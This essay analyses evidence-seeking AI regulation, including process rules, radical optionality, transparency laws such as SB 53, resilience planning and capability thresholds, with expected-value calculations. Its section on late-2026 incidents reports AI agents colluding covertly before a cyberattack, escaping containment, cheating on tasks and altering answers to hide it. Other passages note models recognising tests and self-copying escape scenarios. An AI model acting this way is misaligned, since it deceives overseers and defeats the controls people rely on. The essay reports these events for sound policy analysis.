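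*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed US rules and requests for information. Allowing for length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, and universities, government bodies and civil-society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. So companies do not seem to be overwhelming regulators with studies, at least in public comments. But the comments cannot reveal the bias that most concerns Casper and colleagues, which arises earlier, when companies decide what to study and publish.

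### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues divide AI rules into two kinds. *Substantive regulation* limits what developers can do with their systems, while *process regulation* limits how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these can supply the missing information.

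They list 15 objectives for evidence-seeking policy, which fall into four groups:

- A government institute would study AI risks and evaluate systems.
- Developers would register their most advanced systems and document eight things: basic facts and intended uses, their own risk assessments, independent assessments, plans to reduce risks, monitoring after release, security, computing power and shutdown procedures.
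- The government would see these documents in full and the public would see redacted versions, while courts could compare a company's documents with those of its competitors.
- Developers would label AI-generated content and report serious incidents, and the law would protect whistleblowers.

By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 and partly adopted five as of February 2025. The United Kingdom and the United States had adopted only the institute.

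The emphasis on documents has a legal reason. Casper and colleagues quote a guide warning companies that an engineer's email about a design problem could later help an opponent in court. Companies therefore have an incentive not to write dangers down. If the law required every developer to assess dangers, staying silent would no longer be the safest choice.

Process rules can also work with cruder definitions. Newsom and the 17 researchers both questioned rules that apply above a certain level of computing power, and Casper and colleagues agree that computing power can be a poor guide to danger. But if a registration rule covers the wrong company, the main harm is some unnecessary paperwork.

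Companies might fear that the information will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, and that informing policymakers is the purpose of evidence-based policy.

The threshold calculation used earlier for laboratory safeguards also shows why cheap rules need less evidence. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. A reporting rule that costs $100 million and reduces the chance of catastrophe by one-hundredth of its original value is worth adopting if the chance without the rule is above 0.1 percent. A moratorium that costs $1 trillion and halves the chance is worth adopting only if the chance without it is above 20 percent. A larger estimate of the damage would lower both thresholds, but the moratorium's would still be 200 times as high.

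The reporting rule is worth adopting only if the reports are informative. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that tests before release do not reliably predict how a system will behave in use. Models have also become better at recognising when they are being tested. A developer could honestly report a reassuring result and be wrong, and a government that relied on it might be worse off than one that knew it lacked evidence.

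The distinction between process and substantive rules can also be unclear. SB 1047 would have required safety plans, a process rule, but its shutdown requirement would have ruled out some systems. A legislature unsure about the risks could have considered the two requirements separately.

The two camps are closer than their arguments suggest, and their remaining disagreement is mainly about substantive rules. The 2024 statement also called for more transparency, incident reporting and perhaps a registry of capable models. In 2025 Bommasani and many of the same colleagues went further, recommending that governments make major AI companies disclose more about their safety practices and protect outside researchers from legal threats. Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor all helped write the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*.

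### The evidence dilemma and the 1 percent argument

AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Governments that act early may adopt useless or harmful rules that become entrenched, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma" and describe it without recommending a policy.

The philosopher Richard Chappell thinks even a small chance of disaster justifies some precautions. In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, he argues that reasonable people should assign at least a 1 percent chance to superintelligent AI arriving within five years, and that nobody can be confident humanity would survive it for long. He concludes that the risk warrants urgent research and precautionary measures, but does not specify what form they should take.

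The 1 percent is the chance that superintelligence arrives, so the chance of catastrophe is lower. If one in ten such arrivals ended in disaster, the chance of catastrophe would be 0.1 percent, which is at the threshold for the reporting rule above and far below the threshold for the moratorium. Anyone who considers extinction much worse than a $10 trillion loss should accept more costly precautions, but the argument still doesn't show which ones would work.

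One critic replied to Chappell that an average decade has far less than a 1 percent chance of producing superintelligence, and that current language models are not a path to it. The critic also said that many people already work on AI risk and that nobody can usefully study a technology that doesn't exist. The last point is the most serious, because a precaution that cannot reduce a risk is useless however large the risk. But it has become less convincing as existing systems have begun to misbehave in ways that researchers can study.

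### How AI differs from the origin question

The origin question concerns a single past event, and much of the evidence has been lost or is under China's control. Researchers can learn something about the AI cruxes, which concern the future, from every new system. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. METR's three-hour measurement followed within about three months.

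This steady supply of evidence comes largely from companies building more powerful systems. Waiting therefore makes an answer more likely, but the possible danger grows in the meantime. If lawmakers wait a year to understand today's systems, they will then have to decide what to do about the newer ones built during that year.

Governments also have more power to obtain evidence about AI than about the origin of COVID-19. A US law could require a company in California to share its test results, but it could not open laboratory records in Wuhan. Policies that seek evidence are therefore more promising for AI. Governments can even influence the answer to the third crux by requiring better safeguards or paying for research on them.

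The central questions about AI risk may still not be resolved in time. A disaster could show that the systems were dangerous, but too late to prevent it. Years without a disaster would be reassuring but could not prove that the next system is safe. Casper and colleagues cite the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had nine successful launches before its fatal tenth. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, nine successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28 percent. AI's safety record is harder to interpret because developers keep releasing systems more capable than the ones that produced it.

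### What the second half of 2026 added

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running internally attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that the agents had been communicating and working together beforehand. Agents from Anthropic had also reached the internet from a supposedly secure environment and hacked into companies. In September, Bengio told the UN Security Council that agents had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and had altered their answers to hide it (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*).

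These incidents are most relevant to the second crux, because the agents acted against their instructions. They are strong evidence that AI systems can pursue unintended goals outside experiments designed to provoke such behaviour. The agents seem to have been trying to succeed at their tasks, which is very different from trying to take power from people. So although a sceptic can no longer call the problem hypothetical, they can still expect developers to correct it.

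The escapes also bear on the third crux, because the developers' containment failed. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, which the United Nations published on 1 July, had already warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Bengio told the Security Council that the leading companies "offer no convincing technical solutions". Safeguards could still catch up, because developers can learn from the failures they detect, but undetected failures are more worrying and nobody can count them.

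The clearest recent evidence on the first crux comes from cryptography. *AI Discoveries Prompt Urgent Call to Strengthen Encryption* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that on 2 December the US government said AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems now in use. Specialists have spent decades looking for such weaknesses, so this is a good reason to expect AI to surpass people in difficult technical work sooner, but it is not evidence about what goals more capable systems will have.

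The attack on Hugging Face may affect policy more than its value as evidence would suggest. OpenAI has published its own page about the incident, so people who disagree about extinction can agree that the attack happened, whereas they still dispute whether there was a lab leak in Wuhan. Members of Congress soon demanded urgent action to prevent another attack. Scott Alexander thought this kind of event could help people coordinate, even if it taught experts little.

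## AI measures proposed as worth taking whatever the answer

Some AI policies are meant to appeal to people who disagree about the danger. Governments could prepare to regulate without yet doing so, require developers to publish their safety plans, or get ready to recover from accidents. They could also agree on limits that take effect only if AI reaches a certain level. All of these have some downside if the danger proves small, and it is doubtful whether any would be enough to deal with a large one.

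### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock, who work at the research institute LawAI, call their strategy *radical optionality*. Governments would avoid heavy regulation for now but quickly build up the staff, information and legal powers to regulate well later. The argument has four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that AI will bring changes as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution within ten years.
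2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what risks and benefits they will bring, or how best to handle them.
3. A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will need some government oversight.
4. Building the capacity for that oversight takes years, so governments can't wait until the systems exist.

The strategy therefore isn't sound under every view of AI. Someone who is sure that transformative AI is 50 years away can reject the first assumption, and Winter and Bullock accept that most of their measures would be redundant if progress stalled. The third assumption is easier to defend because, as they point out, even keen supporters of free markets don't want private citizens to buy nuclear weapons.

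The fourth is a good reason to start early, but also a reason to worry that the strategy will be too slow. If a competent agency takes five years to build and the dangerous systems arrive in three, the agency will be two years late even if work starts today.

The table lists their measures, with my assessment of each.

| Measure | Who loses if the risk proves small | What is still missing if it proves large |
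|---|---|---|
| Transparency, reporting and audits | Developers, mainly through audits | A power to act on what the reports reveal |
| Whistleblower protection | Employers who face weak lawsuits | The same power |
| Sharing information between agencies and with allies | Taxpayers | The same power |
| Flexible rules and definitions | Developers, if an agency extends its reach | An agency willing to use them in time |
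| Government and independent testing of models | Taxpayers | Tests that reliably detect danger |
| Security against theft of AI models | Developers who pay for it | Protection from the developer's own mistakes |
| Hiring experts | Taxpayers | Legal powers for the experts to use |
| Not overriding state AI laws too early | Developers who face conflicting state rules | A national rule |

### Who would pay

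Winter and Bullock say the burden on AI companies would be negligible and the costs would be "measurable in taxpayer dollars". Their best example is a reporting rule that the US Commerce Department proposed under President Biden. It would have required about five companies to send the government one email every few months with information such as their safety-test results. OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes, but no affected company objected to the basic idea. The department abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the order it was based on.

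Reporting tests by email costs little only because the companies already run them. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that audits cost more. They also want voluntary security standards, which companies would have to pay to meet and which the government could make a condition of its contracts. Their claim is therefore about right for reporting but too optimistic for audits and security.

Small burdens also matter more than usual if AI is as valuable as Winter and Bullock think it might be. If AI would add $10 trillion a year to world output, delaying those gains by a day would forfeit about $27 billion, probably more than the measure causing the delay costs taxpayers. Having to wait for an auditor's approval might cause a delay that long, though having to send an email wouldn't.

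### The 5 percent argument in numbers

Winter and Bullock want governments to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on these preparations. They argue that even a 5 percent chance of some positive effect would justify the cost a thousand times over.

That depends on how large the effect is. If a programme has a 5 percent chance of working, its expected benefit is:

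0.05 × (fall in the chance of catastrophe if it works) × (loss from a catastrophe)

With the $10 trillion loss used earlier, a $1 billion programme breaks even if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points when it works, which seems achievable. But its expected benefit could never reach a thousand times its cost. Even if the programme prevented an otherwise certain catastrophe when it worked, the expected benefit would be $500 billion, or 500 times the cost.

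The claim can still be true if the stakes are much higher. Suppose the loss is $1,000 trillion, somewhat less than a decade of world output. A $1 billion programme that cuts the chance of that loss by 2 percentage points when it works would then repay its cost a thousand times. If it cut the chance by only a thousandth of a percentage point when it works, its expected benefit would be $500 million, half its cost. Winter and Bullock say that almost anything that "even marginally" improves the odds is justified, but they never estimate the size of the improvement.

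The argument is also about a whole programme, but a government has to decide how much to spend on it. Using the $10 trillion figure, if the first $1 billion would cut the chance by 1 percentage point if it works, that spending is worth $5 billion. If the next $1 billion would cut the chance by only another tenth of a point, it is worth $500 million, and the government should not spend it. Spending should stop well short of "almost unlimited", especially when the same money could prevent pandemics.

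Finally, Winter and Bullock's calculation assumes that a failed programme only wastes money. Suppose a $1 billion programme has a 5 percent chance of preventing a loss of $100 billion, for an expected net gain of $4 billion. A 4 percent chance that it leads to a bad rule costing $100 billion would cancel that gain. So a small chance of being useful justifies the money only if the chance of comparable harm is even smaller. I think it is smaller for hiring experts and testing models.

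### Transparency laws

Some of these measures are already law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

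The European Union's code of practice requires more detail. According to Winter and Bullock, a company that signs the code has to write a safety and security framework and a report on how each model complies with that framework, and sometimes has to send these to the European AI Office. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. The Act presumes that those duties apply above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The AI Office's power to fine companies for breaking these duties was due to begin in August 2026.

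If the risk proves small, AI companies will have wasted some staff time, although the largest had already been publishing similar plans voluntarily. The state laws will probably not be enough if the risk proves large. California can penalise a developer for breaking its own plan, but the law doesn't set a minimum level of safety that the plan must achieve, so a company can comply by publishing a weak plan and following it.

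The thresholds are a more immediate problem. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far less. Some of the world's most capable models may therefore fall below California's threshold. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have had the same problem because it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model underlying its leading system. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update the definition, which is much quicker than passing a new law.

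A rule that applies only when a company releases a model would also miss the risks from models it runs internally. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's figures include three unreleased models from August to November 2026, the latest of which was markedly more capable than any it had released. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI. SB 53 partly covers these risks by requiring large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

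Employees may notice dangers that these summaries leave out. SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks only if their job is to assess or manage such risks, so an engineer who finds a problem by chance may not be covered. California's general whistleblower law covers reports of illegal acts, but a dangerous model can be legal. A bipartisan bill in Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover reports of "substantial and specific" dangers even when nobody has broken a law.

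In 2025 Congress considered barring states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. Winter and Bullock oppose overriding state laws before a federal rule exists to replace them, partly because Congress passes so few laws that it would be unlikely to reverse the decision. Their argument makes sensible use of *option value*, the value of keeping a choice open. If the risk proves small, the harm is that companies had to comply with several sets of state rules in the meantime.

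### Preparing to recover from accidents

Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject extinction forecasts as a basis for policy, favour *resilience*, which means taking steps before an accident to limit the damage when one happens. One example is using AI to find and fix software flaws before attackers exploit them. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they prefer resilience to keeping powerful AI in the hands of a few companies, where a failure at any one could do enormous damage. Resilience is therefore partly an alternative to strict licensing, though a government could adopt both.

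Jackson (2026) makes a more self-interested case in the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*. The paper argues that accidents will become normal in a world full of AI agents, because failures in complex, tightly connected systems interact in ways nobody can foresee. A country that handles accidents well would keep more of AI's benefits and could overtake a rival that developed advanced AI first. In Jackson's illustration, the runner-up starts later but eventually pulls ahead because its accident costs are 5 percent lower.

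How long the runner-up takes to catch up depends on how much harm accidents do. Suppose AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year and the leader has a ten-year head start. If the leader loses 95 a year to accidents, it gains a net 5 a year and is 50 ahead when the runner-up begins. The runner-up loses about 90 a year, so it gains nearly 10 and catches up in less than 11 years. But if the leader loses only 20 a year to accidents, catching up takes 800 years. The competitive argument is strong only if accidents cancel most of AI's benefits.

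There is a better argument for resilience if the risk is small. Backup systems for hospitals and power grids also help against storms and human hackers, so they may be worth having even if AI never causes a serious accident. That would make them no-regret measures in the strict sense. Resilience offers little against human extinction, because nobody can prepare to recover from it. Jackson's four scenarios run from large net benefits to near-catastrophic net costs but do not include extinction.

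Recovery also depends on many organisations acting together. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that AI companies have planned in some detail how to prevent disasters but have barely planned how everyone would respond if prevention failed. For example, company policies have no clear response to a model that copies itself out of the company's control but can't improve itself further. The cloud providers and agencies that would have to help don't know each other's plans.

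Mengesha's solution borrows from robust decision making, which tests plans against many possible futures. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios. AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for these scenarios in advance, saying what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority would then look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. A company could gain advantages in government contracts for a good plan and forfeit a bond if it failed to act as promised.

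This proposal is unusually easy to support because people who disagree about how likely a scenario is can still say what they would do if it happened. If none of the scenarios happens, the losses are the time staff spent writing the plans and the use of the money companies had tied up in bonds. If one does happen, the plans will help most if it develops slowly enough for people to carry them out. A system that escaped and did its damage within an hour would leave little time to coordinate.

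### Limits that bind only above a threshold

Another way to handle a disputed question is a conditional limit, which imposes most of its burden only if measurements show that AI has crossed some line. People who think that will never happen should therefore expect little burden from it. Several AI companies already have such rules for themselves, with stricter safeguards at higher levels of capability.

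On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed industry-wide limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes their two principles. The first is to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, with limits that can loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second is to require companies to show that they have adequate safeguards before they pass each threshold.

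OpenAI wants to measure progress by *perplexity*, which describes how badly a model predicts text. If pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th piece of a text that is N pieces long, then:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ ln pᵢ)

A model that gives every correct piece of text a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a lower score is better. The *pretraining loss* that researchers often quote is the logarithm of perplexity. They measure it after a model has learned to predict text and before later training teaches it to solve problems and follow instructions.

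The main weakness of the measure is that loss does not depend on *reinforcement learning*, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this point in his reply to OpenAI on 4 December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes shared measures and publishes Anthropic's own loss figures, but argues that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises two of Anthropic's concerns. A limit on loss would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and companies could use the time under the limit to find better ways to train models. Lorica also gives an example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, with roughly the same pretraining loss. A limit on loss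 that allowed GPT-4o would also have allowed o3, although they scored 127 and 149 on a scale of capability, largely because of reinforcement learning.

Kaplan's criticism is convincing against a limit based on loss alone. But, as Kaplan notes, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested combining loss with other measurements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls loss a good candidate for one metric in such a combination. The piece quotes a commentator who thinks loss is much better than computing power alone, because companies are learning to get more from the same amount of computing.

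Others would limit computing power anyway, but only what companies use to make AI more capable. Companies would then try to relabel that work as something else. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, therefore prefer a definition that wrongly includes some harmless work over one that misses work that speeds up AI. That makes the limit harder to evade, but it would also restrict some useful research, even if the danger proved small.

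Every measure also has to keep up with the models. The title of a November report by the testing organisation METR says that capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

### Whether sceptics should accept a capability limit

A sceptic should accept a threshold only if it rarely limits safe systems, however accurate its measurements are. Suppose a dangerous system would cause a loss of $10 trillion, and a binding limit would prevent this but forgo $1 trillion of benefits. Someone who puts the chance that the next system is dangerous at 20 percent would accept the limit without any measurement, since it prevents an expected loss of $2 trillion. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1 percent expects it to prevent a loss of only $10 billion. Even if the threshold caught every dangerous system, that person should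 accept it only if it limited fewer than about 1 percent of the safe ones.

A threshold based on capability alone would stop both safe and dangerous systems until their developers had proved that their safeguards worked. In an eight-week attempt to agree about AI risk, the sceptical and concerned groups both expected very powerful AI by 2100 but disagreed about whether it would lead to catastrophe. The sceptics would therefore expect a capability limit to take effect but still think it unnecessary.

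They would more easily accept a threshold closer to the danger itself, such as that project's crux about whether testers would find an AI system able to copy itself and avoid being shut down. OpenAI's post moves in this direction by saying the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

Constantin points out that the post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen if one didn't. The education researcher Stephen Downes dismisses the proposal as a "fancy" way of saying that there are no limits (Downes, 2026). That is fair so far, though companies or governments could still supply the missing details. They have reason to do so soon, because Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players who didn't know where a catastrophic threshold lay stopped investing enough to avoid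 it, even though they preferred to cooperate.

In September, after an agent escaped from a secure environment, OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models. The company says this came "at a real competitive cost", according to Constantin. So a company will sometimes stop without a law requiring it, but it loses ground to rivals that carry on. Under one of its policies, Anthropic can lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without them. If the risk proves large, conditional limits could be enough only if they bind every leading developer and the tests detect the danger before it causes damage.

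### Fears that capacity will grow into control

Critics of regulation worry that an agency built to prepare for heavy regulation will find reasons to impose it. Winter and Bullock describe this as the fear that giving regulators hammers will lead them to "hallucinate nails". They take the worry seriously, and reply that elected politicians should oversee the agencies and that their proposed measures are hard to abuse because they mostly involve gathering information and hiring people.

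The reply works well for whistleblower protection and testing but less well for flexible definitions. An agency that can redefine which models a law covers can extend it to small companies that legislators meant to leave alone. An earlier version of SB 1047 had a definition that officials could update, and its sponsors probably added the $100 million threshold to reassure small companies. A legislature could get most of the benefit by letting the agency change the technical test for a powerful model while fixing a minimum company size in the law.

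Winter and Bullock also argue that regulatory systems are hard to change once they exist. They make this point against detailed early rules, but it applies to reporting duties too. If AI proves fairly harmless, companies may still be filing reports in 2040 because nobody repealed the requirement. An expiry date would help, but it would also give opponents an easy way to end a rule that was working.

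Emergency powers carry the greatest danger of abuse, and Winter and Bullock deliberately leave them out of their package, citing a dispute in which the US Department of War appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. But a government might want those same powers if an AI system were out of control. Without them, the package is safer if the risk is small but less adequate if it is large.

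Some critics would leave the job to private bodies that set and check standards. Such bodies might well write better rules than a government could, but a voluntary body can't force a reckless company to obey. The leading proposals for private governance also rely on a competent public office to license or supervise these bodies, so even supporters of private governance have reason to want some of this public capacity.

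### Why advocates of a halt want more

People who want governments to prohibit AI that surpasses humans have the opposite complaint. If such systems could escape human control, even a well-informed agency might be unable to stop a disaster. Winter and Bullock agree that stronger rules may become necessary, but they expect the government to recognise when that happens and still have time to act. Someone who thinks a dangerous system might hide its intentions has little reason to expect this.

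Winter and Bullock reply that advocates of a halt should support the less demanding measures anyway while still campaigning for more. They wrote in April 2026 that a treaty banning the most advanced AI had "no realistic chance" of becoming law soon. That may still be true, but the politics have changed since. By November the heads of OpenAI were writing that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future.

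The reply also depends on modest measures not making a halt less likely. Suppose a halt would remove 50% of the risk and a transparency law would remove 1%. An advocate of a halt should support the law unless passing it would lower the chance of a halt by more than about 2 percentage points. A drop that small could plausibly happen if legislators felt they had dealt with AI. In the 1992 climate negotiations, the US government promoted "no regrets" measures while refusing binding emissions targets.

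Incident reports could also have the opposite effect, by persuading legislators that a halt is needed. Nobody has measured which effect is larger for AI. Legislators who want these measures to lead to stronger ones when necessary could write the next step into the same law, for example by requiring a developer to suspend a system that evades its monitoring until independent testers are satisfied.
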